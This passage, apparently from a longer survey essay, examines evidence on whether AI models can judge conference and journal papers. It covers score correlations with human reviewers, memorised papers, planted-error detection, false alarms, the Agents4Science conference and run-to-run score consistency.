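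Newer models give accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, at least on average. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human reviewers on 300 ICLR 2026 papers, made up of 100 orals, 100 posters and 100 rejections matched by topic. They removed any sign of the decision from the files and chose models whose training ended before the papers were submitted. The median score was 6 for accepted papers and 4 for rejected ones with both GPT-5.4 and Claude, and 8 and 6 with Gemini.

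None of the models could distinguish orals from posters. The median human score rose from 5.33 for posters to 6.5 for orals, while each model's median stayed the same. This matters little for a conference that only needs to accept or reject papers, but it suggests that the models can tell weak papers from decent ones but miss what made people single out the best. The comparison is imperfect because each human score was an average over several reviewers, while each AI score came from a single review.

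Gemini's scores also show how a decent ranking can produce bad decisions. The prompt's scale defined a 6 as "marginally above the acceptance threshold", and Gemini's median score for papers that ICLR had rejected was 6. A conference that accepted every paper scoring 6 or higher would have accepted most of those rejected papers.

### Why correlations run from zero to above 0.6

Other studies ask how closely AI scores track human scores, whatever the decision was. Their correlations differ enormously.

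*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) used three models to review 50 ICLR 2026 papers in the versions that reviewers had originally seen. Later versions may already have fixed the problems those reviewers raised. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) tested six models with five prompts each on 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main computational linguistics conferences. Baumann and colleagues also generated new AI reviews for 60 ICLR 2026 papers.

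| Study | Model | Human score used for comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fichtl and colleagues | GPT-5 | Average of about four reviewers | 0.62 |
| | Qwen3 | Same | 0.13 |
| | Llama 4 | Same | −0.01 |
| Baumann and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | One reviewer at a time | 0.26 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Same | 0.12 |
| Hatzel and colleagues | GPT-5.4, average of five prompts | The closest reviewer | 0.25 |
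| | GPT-5.4, best prompt | Same | 0.38 |
| | Qwen3.6, average of five prompts | Same | 0.28 |

Fichtl and colleagues gave all three models the same papers and instructions, and the results clearly depended on the model. Llama 4 scored nearly every paper an 8, so its scores can't track human decisions. GPT-5 was also too generous, averaging 6.8 against 4.3 for people, but it scored accepted papers an average of 0.87 points higher than rejected ones, a little over half the human gap of 1.53.

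Some of the difference between 0.62 and 0.26 comes from the human scores used in the comparison. Suppose each reviewer's score is a shared view plus independent noise, with the same amount of noise for every reviewer. Baumann and colleagues found that the scores of two ICLR 2026 reviewers of the same paper correlate at only 0.18. An AI whose scores matched the shared view exactly would then correlate at √0.18, or about 0.42, with a single reviewer, and at about 0.68 with the average of four reviewers, because averaging cancels some of the noise. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.1's 0.26 against single reviewers is equivalent to about 0.42 against an average of four.

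That still leaves a gap between 0.42 and 0.62, which could be due to chance. With only 50 papers, the 95% interval around 0.62 runs from roughly 0.41 to 0.77, so the true value may be anywhere from mediocre to as high as the noise in human judgments allows.

Hatzel and colleagues compared each AI score with the closest human score, which inflates the AI's measured agreement with people. If two people gave a paper 2 and 4 and the AI gave it 3.5, only the 4 counts. Qwen3.6's scores had a correlation of 0.28 with human scores under this method. Human reviewers of these papers had a correlation of 0.264 with each other without it, so the results do not show that Qwen3.6 agrees with people as well as they agree with each other.

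The prompt also had a large effect. GPT-5.4 scored 0.25 on average and 0.38 with its best prompt, and no single prompt was best for every model. A conference would have to choose its prompt before seeing the human scores, so reporting only the prompt that turned out best overstates the results it could expect. Even with prompts chosen in hindsight, the smallest average error for any model was 0.65 points on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 0.68 for giving every paper a 2.5.

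Correlations also depend on which papers are in the sample. With its best prompt, Qwen3.6 reached 0.385 on all 984 papers, but no prompt took it above 0.251 among the accepted papers or 0.189 among the rejected ones. When a sample mixes strong and weak papers, a model can raise its correlation just by telling the two groups apart. Conference decisions are hardest for the many papers of middling quality, where the correlation is likely to be lower.

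Finally, many models use only a small part of the scale. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) ran twenty current models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on papers submitted to ICLR 2027, where ratings go from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). On the main sample of 24 papers, the models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers did so in 60 of 72. Two of the strongest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each gave a 2 to 23 of the 24 papers.

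The models treated outstanding papers in much the same way. Guo had them review papers that had won awards at leading conferences, excluding any that a model recognised. The two GPT models rated the remaining papers 1 or 2 in 34 of 40 reviews. A conference that rejected every paper these models scored below 3 would have rejected most of its award winners.

Guo also asked each model to estimate the paper's percentile among all submissions, from 0 for the weakest to 100 for the strongest, and these estimates predicted decisions better than the models' ratings did. The test used 40 decided ICLR 2026 papers, excluding any that a model recognised. GPT-6.1 Sol's AUC was 0.49 with ratings, no better than chance, and 0.66 with percentiles. GPT-6 Astra's rose from 0.51 to 0.72 and Gemini 4 Argon's from 0.84 to 0.92. The sample is too small for the exact values to be reliable, but the two GPT models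 probably did benefit from being asked for the same judgment in a different form.

A better prompt can also bring AI scores closer to human scores with almost no improvement in how the AI ranks papers. Guo cites work by Qin and colleagues in which adding guidance for area chairs to the prompt cut the average gap between AI and human scores from 1.46 points to 0.20. The guidance corrected how harshly the AI scored papers overall, but the rank correlation rose only from 0.377 to 0.387, so the AI was hardly better at telling which papers deserved higher scores.

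### Scores that help make the decision

Comparisons with acceptance decisions have a more basic flaw because those decisions are based partly on human scores. Human scores would therefore predict the decisions to some extent even if the scores were worthless.

If a reviewer scored papers by rolling a die and those scores counted toward the decision, they would still predict acceptance with an AUC of about 0.71. This assumes that each paper has three other reviewers, who agree with each other as weakly as ICLR reviewers do, and that the conference accepts the top third of papers by average score. The die rolls contain no information about the papers, but they predict acceptance because they make up a quarter of each paper's average.

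This is the same as the 0.710 that Baumann and colleagues found for AI reviews at ICLR 2026. The AI scores in that study came from reviews that people had submitted as their own, so area chairs had read them along with the rest. The AI scores could still reflect some judgment despite matching the die, since area chairs may have discounted reviews that looked machine-written. But an AUC of 0.710 is not good evidence of judgment, and the 0.822 for human scores is also inflated, because area chairs read those scores too.

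The data contain a sign of this effect. When Baumann and colleagues averaged all the reviews of these papers, human and AI together, the AUC rose to 0.884, higher than for either kind alone. The AI reviews may have added useful information, but a simpler explanation is that the average of all the scores is closest to what the area chair saw.

When a study generates AI reviews after the decisions have been made, the comparison favors human reviewers, because only their scores influenced those decisions. An AI that matches the decisions slightly less often than human reviewers do may have judged the papers worse, or may only have lacked that influence.

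### Models that remember the papers

The other problem with these comparisons favours the AI, because ICLR publishes its decisions and reviews, and a model trained after a conference may have read about the papers it judges. Guo mentions a test by Georgantas in which an AI's first-pass score reached an AUC of 0.82 on 300 ICLR papers that had already been decided, the same as the human scores in Baumann and colleagues' study. Such a result could reflect good judgment, memory of the published outcomes, or both.

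Guo tested how much current models had memorized about papers by giving them only titles, with web search turned off, and asking whether they had seen each paper and who wrote it. The test used 60 decided ICLR 2026 papers, 30 ICLR 2027 submissions and 20 invented titles.

Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of the 60 decided papers. It named a first author for 27 of them, all correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 24 and named every first author correctly. Neither claimed to know any of the invented titles, so they were not just saying yes to every title. Opus 5.5 recognised the most prominent papers most often, with ten of the 15 orals, but it also recognised six of the 15 rejected papers and four of the 15 withdrawn ones. It recognised two of the 30 new submissions.

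The problem varies widely between companies. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra recognised none of the 60 titles, and Gemini 4 Argon recognised one. However, models might recognise more papers from the full text than from the title alone.

An AI reviewer can recognise a paper without recalling whether it was accepted, and there is little evidence that recognition changes its verdicts. In 14 of its reviews of papers that had already been accepted or rejected, Opus 5.5 wrote that it recognised the paper. It accepted five of the 14, as its treatment of comparable papers would predict. Guo adds that Konan and colleagues found GPT-5.5 no more accurate on papers it recognised than on others.

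Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, behaved very differently. It reported recognising 11 decided papers and accepted all 11, when about five acceptances were expected. ICLR had rejected three of them and one had been withdrawn, so the model wasn't recalling the decisions. It may not have been recalling the papers either. It recognised only one of the 60 titles, yet it also reported recognising 19 submissions to ICLR 2027 that first appeared online months after its release, and it accepted 15 of those. A model's statement that it recognises a paper is therefore a poor test of memory. Perhaps Opus 4.6 tends both to accept papers that read like typical published ones and to report recognising them.

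The clean solution is to test a model on papers whose fate nobody knows yet.

### AI against a third human reviewer

ICLR 2027 made that possible because it released its initial reviews in early November 2026 and will announce decisions on December 16. Guo compared AI and human reviewers between those dates. For each paper with three human reviews, he set one reviewer aside at random and averaged the other two reviewers' scores. He then checked whether the reviewer he had set aside or the AI's percentile agreed better with that average. This avoids both problems, because no decision existed for a model to remember and no area chair had yet combined the scores.

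Human reviewers agree only weakly with each other, so the baseline for AI reviewers is low. Across all 36,464 submissions with three reviews, one reviewer's rating had a rank correlation of 0.20 with the average of the other two.

All three models in the larger test scored higher than the third human reviewer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.44 on 99 papers, and the reviewer scored 0.23 on the same papers. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.31 and 0.32 on 119 papers, and the reviewer scored 0.14.

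The advantage over a third reviewer was 0.21 for Opus 5.5, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.42. It was 0.17 for each of the two GPT models, with intervals from −0.04 to about 0.37. All three intervals include zero, so the models may be no better than a third reviewer, though they are probably not much worse.

Guo grouped the models' percentiles into four levels, in the same proportions as the human ratings, to check whether the models did better because a percentile is finer than a four-point rating. The advantage remained, at 0.18 to 0.22, and for Opus 5.5 the interval now just excluded zero (0.02 to 0.42). In a separate sample of 24 papers, 16 of the 20 models did better than the human reviewer and some did worse, with differences from −0.11 to 0.28, so the result may not carry over to every model.

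The papers were not quite typical either. Guo needed a public preprint of each submission and found one for only 29% of those he tried, and papers with preprints had slightly higher ratings. He corrected for the difference in ratings, but some differences in subject remained.

Guo reports that in an earlier comparison, Jiang and Ng found a correlation of 0.42 between their AI reviewer and one human reviewer at ICLR 2025, and 0.41 between two human reviewers. Together, the two studies suggest that a good AI reviewer now predicts other reviewers' opinions about as well as another human reviewer would, and possibly better.

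That result is weaker than it sounds, because a reviewer could do well on this test by always guessing the conventional opinion, and one who spotted a fatal flaw that the other two had missed would do badly. The test also used percentiles. If the conference had used the models' ratings directly, it would have rejected nearly every paper.

Guo has registered the next test, which will compare the AI percentiles with the actual decisions. It adds 1,000 randomly chosen submissions, reviewed by the two GPT models. He will call an AI comparable to a single human reviewer if their AUCs are within 0.05, and better or worse if they differ by at least 0.10. The human reviewer will have an unfair advantage because area chairs will have seen the human's score but not the AI's. A tie would therefore be a good result for the AI, and a narrow loss would be hard to interpret.

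### Agents4Science, where AI scores had consequences

In all these studies, the AI verdicts either had no effect on the papers or affected them only because reviewers passed the verdicts off as their own. The nearest precedent for giving an AI official power over acceptance is Agents4Science, a one-day online conference in October 2025 for research done mainly by AI. Its organisers describe the process in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025).

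The conference received 315 submissions and desk-rejected 62 as incomplete. Three AI reviewers, built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then scored each of the remaining 253 papers from 1 to 6. The organisers had refined the reviewers' instructions using past ICLR papers to bring the AI scores closer to human ones. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4.0 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then considered the AI and human reviews and accepted 48 papers.

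In practice, the AI could reject papers early but could not accept them. It rejected 174 papers, 69% of those it scored, without any expert assessing them. People then rejected 31 of the 79 papers it passed. If an average score of 4.0 had been enough for acceptance, about two in five of the accepted papers would have been ones the organisers rejected.

On the 79 papers that experts read, GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by 0.91 points on average, Claude Sonnet 4's by 1.09 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.73. On a six-point scale, an error of one point can move many papers across a cutoff of 4.0, and an error of 2.73 is more than half the distance from the worst score to the best.

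Gemini gave much higher scores than the other two models. Its average over all 253 papers was 4.23, above the cutoff, while GPT-5 averaged 2.30 and Claude 3.0. One Gemini review described a paper as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but the human expert thought the paper either had unfinished experiments or reported only the favourable results.

Raising every paper's score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. If Gemini had added two points to every paper, the organisers could have raised the cutoff by two thirds of a point and passed the same papers. The ranking is distorted when some papers' scores are inflated more than others, and an average difference doesn't show whether that happened. The comparison is also skewed because experts saw only papers that the AI reviewers had scored highly. Papers that the AI overrated will be overrepresented in that group, so the gaps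 might be smaller across all the submissions.

The biggest unknown is how many of the 174 papers the AI rejected were good. The organisers could have estimated this by sending a random sample of them to the same experts, but they did not.

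## Whether better reviews mean better decisions

There is now a good deal of evidence that AI reviews find more errors than human reviews and that readers prefer them. Supporters of AI reviewing could also argue from this that an AI should decide which papers are accepted. That argument assumes that whoever writes the better review will make the better decision, and there is very little evidence for this.

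### What readers prefer

The largest test took place at AAAI-26, where Biswas and colleagues gave every main-track paper in full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. They had found that simply asking a chatbot for a review gives poor results, so they split the work into stages. The system first converted each PDF into text with mark-up for equations and tables, because GPT-5, the underlying model, misread some of them in the PDF alone. GPT-5 then examined the paper five times, looking in turn at the story (the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, and whether the evidence supports the main claim), the presentation, the evaluations, the correctness and the significance. It could run code to check mathematics and experiments, and search the web for related work. It drafted a review from its notes, checked the draft for unsupported claims, and revised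 it. A second model screened the finished reviews for problems such as offensive language or revealed identities, and the researchers read the ones it flagged.

OpenAI donated the computing for the 22,977 reviews, which contained no scores or recommendations. The researchers checked 100 of the reviews for invented references, a well-known weakness of chatbots, and found none. They ran the 1,356 citations through a commercial checker and inspected the ten it flagged. The only mistake they found was a real paper credited to the wrong venue.

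Authors and committee members then filled in 5,834 questionnaires, each about one AI or human review, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria and worse on three. These are the five largest advantages and the three disadvantages:

| Statement about the review | AI average compared with human average |
|---|---|
| It accurately identified technical errors | 0.67 higher |
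| It raised points the reader had not considered | 0.61 higher |
| It suggested useful changes to the presentation | 0.54 higher |
| It suggested useful changes to the research design | 0.49 higher |
| It was thorough | 0.48 higher |
| It overemphasised minor issues | 0.38 higher (worse) |
| It made technical errors of its own | 0.22 higher (worse) |
| It made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 higher (worse) |

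Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from the AI. The differences were also larger among authors, who returned more than half of the questionnaires. Authors have a reason to resent a human review that recommends rejection, whereas the AI reviews could not make recommendations. Resentment can't be the whole explanation, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough. But the survey includes few responses from the people who have to use these reviews to make decisions. Senior committee members returned 117 questionnaires about AI reviews, and area chairs returned 12.

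*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI with stronger human reviewers. The papers came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review faculty members' drafts before submission to a journal. The study used all 124 eligible papers from 2019 to 2026 and their 134 human reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the human review they had received as high or very high quality.

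Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with only the paper and the human reviewers' guidelines, and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the AI review every time. Three former journal editors also ranked ten randomly selected pairs, unaware that one review in each pair came from an AI. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. Thirty judgments is a small sample, but 26 is far more than chance would produce.

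The political scientist Musgrave, who read the study and had Claude Opus 5.5 review it, objects that the judges never saw the papers, so they may have rewarded the form of a review over its substance. That is a fair criticism of the overall ranking, which the AI judge made from the reviews alone. Someone who hasn't read the paper can tell whether a review is clear and detailed, but not whether it missed the paper's main problem.

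The study did have tests to separate form from substance, although Musgrave also claims it had none. King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and separately checked the claims in each review against the paper. According to Turner, the AI kept its advantage after the rewriting, and also when only reviews of similar length were compared. These checks make it unlikely that polish explains the whole result, but they don't show that the AI noticed what mattered most.

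King and Worthington cite two journal studies with conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI and human reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which were which, and gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher marks than people on five of seven criteria. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study of *Nature* papers, where scientists rated each criticism, GPT-5.2 did at least as well as the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers, according to the project's page at Carnegie Mellon University. The best of several reviewers is harder to match than a typical one, so a good recent model probably writes better reviews than a typical human reviewer, at least as readers rate them.

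### How many errors AI reviewers find

Readers may be wrong about which review found more errors, so researchers also plant errors and count how many a reviewer catches. Biswas and colleagues took 120 papers from AAAI-25 and had GPT-5.4 plant 783 flaws, each in its own copy of a paper. They compared the full AAAI-26 system with a single prompt that asked for a review. Another model judged whether each review identified the planted flaw.

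| Type of flaw | Single prompt | The stage that looks for this type | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All flaws | 43% | 61% | 64% |

The staged system found 64% of the flaws and the single prompt found 43%, so how a conference sets up its AI reviewer greatly affects how many flaws it finds. The stage devoted to significance caught 82 of the 154 planted flaws, but the final review mentioned only 69. GPT-5 left out some flaws it had already found, a small failure of judgment about which criticisms to include.

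No people took that test, but a study released in October 2026 by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and his colleagues compared AI with people. They reused an experiment from 2008, in which 607 reviewers read three papers on clinical trials without knowing that they contained planted errors of method, such as faulty random assignment of patients. The reviewers found about 27% of the errors. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that reviewers found about three of nine serious errors on average, and that nearly a quarter of them found one or none.

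Rust's team gave the same task to 15 language models. The Polish technology site Geekweek reports that the best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors and the weakest found more than half. GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%. Models whose weights anyone can download found 66% to 89%.

The models might have read about the 2008 papers during training, so the team also tested them on 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. The models had no internet access, and Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in these papers. Gomenyuk (2026), writing for the Russian science magazine N + 1, adds that the new papers contained the same 14 types of error as the old ones, and that two other Claude models marked the reviews against a fixed answer key. These two might favour a review by another Claude model, but the answer key leaves little room for that, and GPT-6.1 Sol did nearly as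 well.

The gap between 27% and 96% still exaggerates the AI's advantage. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon told *Science* that the comparison is a little unfair because an LLM doesn't stop looking for errors. Nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found one that justified rejection. The models can also apply current standards for running trials, some of which were not yet widely used in 2008.

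Shah's point matters even more for decisions than for reviews. A reviewer who finds one fatal error among nine and stops reading has a detection rate of 11%, but has enough reason to reject the paper and will reach the same verdict as a reviewer who finds all nine. The reviewers who found nothing are more worrying, because they had no grounds to reject a badly flawed trial. The average detection rate doesn't show how many of them there were.

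Clinical trials also suit this kind of checking unusually well because they follow strict procedures, so a model can compare each paper with what a properly run trial should contain. A machine learning paper might propose a new architecture, prove a theorem or introduce a dataset, and no single checklist covers all three.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) instead tested models on 91 real errors from 83 published papers, each serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model at the time found about a fifth of them. Models have improved a lot since, so current ones would probably do much better, but the result suggests that a 99% detection rate for planted errors may not carry over to real ones.

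### How many of the reported errors are real

The AAAI test counted only how many planted errors the system found, and a reviewer that objected to everything would find them all. The staged system could therefore have done better partly by raising more objections. Rust's team did check for false alarms, and according to Geekweek, the models reported flaws in 14% to 29% of cases where nobody had planted any.

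False alarms at that rate would be a serious problem if an AI decided which papers to accept. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 papers contain a serious error, and the AI catches 96 of them. If it also wrongly flags 14% to 29% of the other 900, that adds 126 to 261 sound papers. Between 57% and 73% of the flagged papers would then be sound, so a conference that rejected every flagged paper would reject more sound papers than flawed ones. The real numbers could be better or worse, because the range covers several models, the best of which may raise fewer false alarms, and because conference papers may differ from clinical trials.

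Some of these alarms may have been justified. The models also flagged unaltered papers in leading medical journals, including *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, most often because the conclusions went further than the results. A good human reviewer might well have raised the same objection. A false alarm is harder to define than a missed error, because whether a conclusion goes too far is partly a matter of judgment.

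A case from astrophysics shows how long lists of errors can mislead. In November 2026, a widely shared post claimed to have used Claude Opus 5.5 to find 872 major errors in published papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) replied that many of them were the AI's own mistakes. Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first alleged error on the list was a paper's statement that its simulations of galaxies matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence. The AI's proposed correction relied heavily on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid doing because individual calibrations are known to be uncertain.

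Torrey checked too few claims to estimate how many of the 872 were wrong. But a specialist could spot the problem quickly, while someone outside the field would probably have believed the AI. An area chair who handles papers from neighbouring subfields will often be such an outsider.

Studies disagree about whether AI reviews contain more mistakes than human ones. AAAI-26 respondents thought they did. According to the peer review newsletter Scalene, AI reviewers in the study of *Nature* papers also made more factually incorrect criticisms than people. The AI reviewers misunderstood the conventions of particular subfields, lost track of content in long papers, and inflated minor issues. When their criticisms were correct, though, they tended to be more significant and better supported than those of human reviewers. King and Worthington, by contrast, found that AI reviews had about a third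 of the human rate of incorrect claims.

Newer models may explain part of the difference, since AAAI-26 used GPT-5 and King and Worthington used the later Claude Opus 4.8. Another factor is how many criticisms the AI makes. On a benchmark from the *Nature* project, the CMU team's own reviewing tool made an average of 4.7 criticisms per paper with a precision of 95.5%, meaning that nearly all of its criticisms held up. Two other public tools made 11.1 and 18.6 criticisms per paper, and their precision was below 60%. An organiser can therefore make reviews more accurate by asking for fewer criticisms, at the risk of missing some real flaws. A long list is fine for private feedback, because an author can easily ignore a bad suggestion, but a system that rejects papers needs to be right about each flaw it relies on.

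### From a list of flaws to a decision

Even if an AI could list every real flaw in a paper and no imaginary ones, someone would still have to decide whether to accept the paper. They would need to know which flaws undermine the main claim, which ones the authors could fix before publication, and what the paper would contribute if they did. Then they would have to compare that contribution with those of other papers competing for the same places.

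The same accurate list of flaws can describe a paper that a conference should accept or one that it should reject. For example, two papers might be competing for the last place. One applies a standard method to a new dataset, and its only flaws are an unclear figure and a missing citation. The other proposes a new way to train models but has eight flaws, including too few repeated runs and no comparison with a strong rival method. If the new method is promising and its advantage is large, a few more runs probably won't change the conclusion, and the conference should accept the second paper. But if that paper's whole claim is that its method beats the alternatives, the missing comparison may be enough reason to reject it.

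Counting flaws would be a particularly bad way to decide which papers to accept, because accepted papers contain many. The GPT-5 checker that Bianchi and colleagues ran on published papers found an average of 3.8 objective mistakes per NeurIPS paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025, according to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*. The checker could propose a correct fix for 75.8% of the mistakes it found.

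Attempts to reproduce results raise the same difficulty. Qazinform also reports that researchers at SAI Labs had AI agents rerun experiments from 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, which were among the conference's most highly rated. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34, and more than 80% of the claims in eight. Many of the papers' claims may be wrong, or the agents may have lacked the data, computing power or skill to reproduce them. A conference would have to find out which before using such results to reject papers.

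If a paper has a fatal flaw, such as a false main theorem, it can be rejected without weighing it against other papers. The argument from quality is strongest here, because human committees miss such errors and an AI that catches them would improve decisions. Someone still has to confirm that the error is real, but after that it makes little difference whether the AI or an area chair formally rejects the paper.

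Most acceptance decisions depend on a paper's novelty and significance, which people trust AI reviews least to judge. In the 320 usable written comments from the AAAI-26 survey, the most common complaint was that AI reviews misjudged novelty, significance and impact, and the second was that they overemphasized minor issues. These complaints are related, because a reviewer who can't tell what a paper contributes has no good way to tell which of its flaws matter. Among committee members, 49.4% said the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, while 46.6% said it had found problems a human would have struggled to catch. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

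Part of the weakness may come from how Biswas and colleagues built the system. They told it to compare each paper only with published work at leading venues and to disregard preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. That rule could make an idea that is already known look new, because machine learning researchers often post preprints months before publication. GPT-5's training data also ended in September 2024, about a year before it wrote the reviews. A newer model with a broader search might judge novelty better.

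But a better search only shows whether an idea is new, not whether it is worth having. The models that could separate accepted ICLR papers from rejected ones but not orals from posters may have been unable to judge an idea's worth.

Times Higher Education's *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review* argues that a peer does more than detect errors, because a peer knows a field's live disputes and places the paper within them. It adds that an AI has no stake in whether a finding is true and can't be embarrassed to be wrong. The first point usefully describes what a good reviewer does. The second is less convincing as an argument about accuracy, because a reviewer with a stake in a dispute may also reject a good paper from the other side, and an AI that reliably picked out the important papers would be useful to a conference whether or not it cared about them. Whether an AI can do this is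 the main question, and rating its reviews for thoroughness doesn't test it.

King and Worthington's study can't show whether better reviews mean better decisions either, because RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a journal or meets a particular standard. It asks them to be comprehensive and to help the author revise. Claude received the same instructions in one of the two conditions, so a review that called a paper sound but unimportant would have gone beyond what was asked. Musgrave makes a related objection to judging reviews by a rubric. He thinks the best human reviews identify the most important points and help authors and editors reach a judgment about them, rather than listing every fault. Under a rubric with seven areas, from sources to figures and tables, a review earns credit for covering all of them, even when only one should determine whether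 the paper is accepted.

King and Worthington also did not measure whether authors' revisions made the papers better, or what would happen if a whole field switched to AI reviews. So the study doesn't show that the AI reviews led to better papers, let alone better decisions, but it does show that a current model can beat well-paid experts at writing the kind of review rapidPeer asks for. That is more than most people expected, including King and Worthington.

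Turner would limit AI's role in much the same way. He had earlier argued that AI should check quality and consistency while people judge novelty and feasibility, and he now thinks this may have been too cautious about the help AI can give authors. But he still wants a person to decide what to publish, because deciding whether a sound paper is important enough for a journal means judging what a field should read, and he thinks someone accountable should do that. His argument combines the question of whether an AI can judge importance as well as an editor with the question of whether someone should have to answer for the judgment. Researchers could test the first, but the second would remain even if the AI did well.

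King and Worthington propose that some journals drop routine human reviews, but they would also leave the decision with an editor. The journal would publish an official AI prompt so that authors could run their paper through it and fix what they could before submitting. The editor could then run a second AI review with a private prompt and ask human reviewers for help where necessary. King imagines a review process that takes a week and a half. He also asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should decide what counts as good science. Musgrave similarly worries that such a prompt could lock in whatever views dominated a field when it was written.

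The proposal would probably improve papers, but it would also make the AI review less useful for choosing between them. If every author fixes the flaws that the official prompt can find, the reviews that reach the editor will all list few flaws. Something similar is already happening at conferences. Qazinform reports that in a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to ICML 2026, 31% said feedback from Google's Paper Assistant Tool had led them to run additional experiments before submitting. As authors remove more flaws before they submit, the decision depends more on how much each paper contributes.

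## Whether an AI gives the same paper the same verdict

An AI reviewer can give the same paper different scores, and a small difference can reverse the decision on a paper near the cutoff. A model may score a paper differently the second time it reviews it. The company behind the model may replace it with a stricter version. The conference could also have picked another company's model, which would have ranked the papers differently.

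When verdicts vary between runs, one of two equally good papers at the same conference can be accepted and the other rejected by chance. A new version of the model mainly hurts authors who resubmit a paper, or who tested their draft on the old version and thought it would be accepted. The choice of model applies equally to everyone at a conference, but some rejected papers would have been accepted if the conference had chosen another, equally reasonable model.

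### Repeated runs of one model

A language model writes a review one word or part of a word at a time, and usually picks each one partly at random. The same model can therefore review a paper twice and give different criticisms and scores.

Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland tested whether AI models score the same paper consistently in *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?*, released in October 2026. They had each model review 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. According to Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, the most consistent model was GPT-6 Sol, which gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%. Even so, all ten scores fell within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model.

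Voss is too harsh in calling even a one-point change between two readings of a paper a basic failure in a reviewer, because one stray score in ten is enough to fail this test. If GPT-6 Sol only ever gave a paper one of two neighbouring scores, any two of its runs would match on between 76% and 91% of the papers. The low figure assumes that the runs split five to five whenever they disagreed, and the high figure assumes that only one of the ten differed. According to *DeepInstructor* (2026), two human reviewers of the same ICLR paper give it the same score only 33.9% of the time, although that compares two people, not one person asked twice.

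A one-point difference in score still matters at the cutoff. Suppose a conference accepts papers that score at least 6, and the model gives a paper a 6 in seven runs out of ten and a 5 in the other three. If the conference runs the model once, the paper has a 30% chance of being rejected through bad luck. The organisers could switch off the randomness so that the model always gives the same score, but the author would then be stuck with that score in a close case.

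Some models score the same paper much less consistently than others. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models review ten papers ten times each, on a scale from 1 to 10. For four of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of about half a point. For Gemini 3.5 Flash it was 1.24 points, so two of its scores for the same paper would typically differ by more than a point.

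Even tiny changes in scores can scramble a ranking if a model gives most papers nearly the same score. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, score the abstracts of 11,513 papers three times. The standard deviation of a paper's scores averaged only 0.23 points, but the correlation between rankings from different runs averaged just 0.36.

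A model can also give the same ratings every time and still be useless. When Guo re-ran GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on his main sample of ICLR 2027 submissions, all 24 ratings from each model stayed the same. But both models rated nearly every paper a 2, and a reviewer that gave every paper a 2 would be just as consistent. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which spread its ratings more widely around the cutoff, moved five of the 24 papers across it on the re-run, and Claude Opus 5.5 moved one.

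More elaborate systems may give less repeatable verdicts. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark that uses AI judges to grade research by AI agents, passes a submission only if the submission meets every relevant item on a rubric, so a different judgment on one item can reverse the verdict. If a system made 20 independent checks and repeated its answer to each one 98% of the time, it would repeat all 20 answers only 67% of the time. Splitting a review into stages helps an AI find more flaws, but decisions could become less stable if a conference made acceptance depend on every stage.

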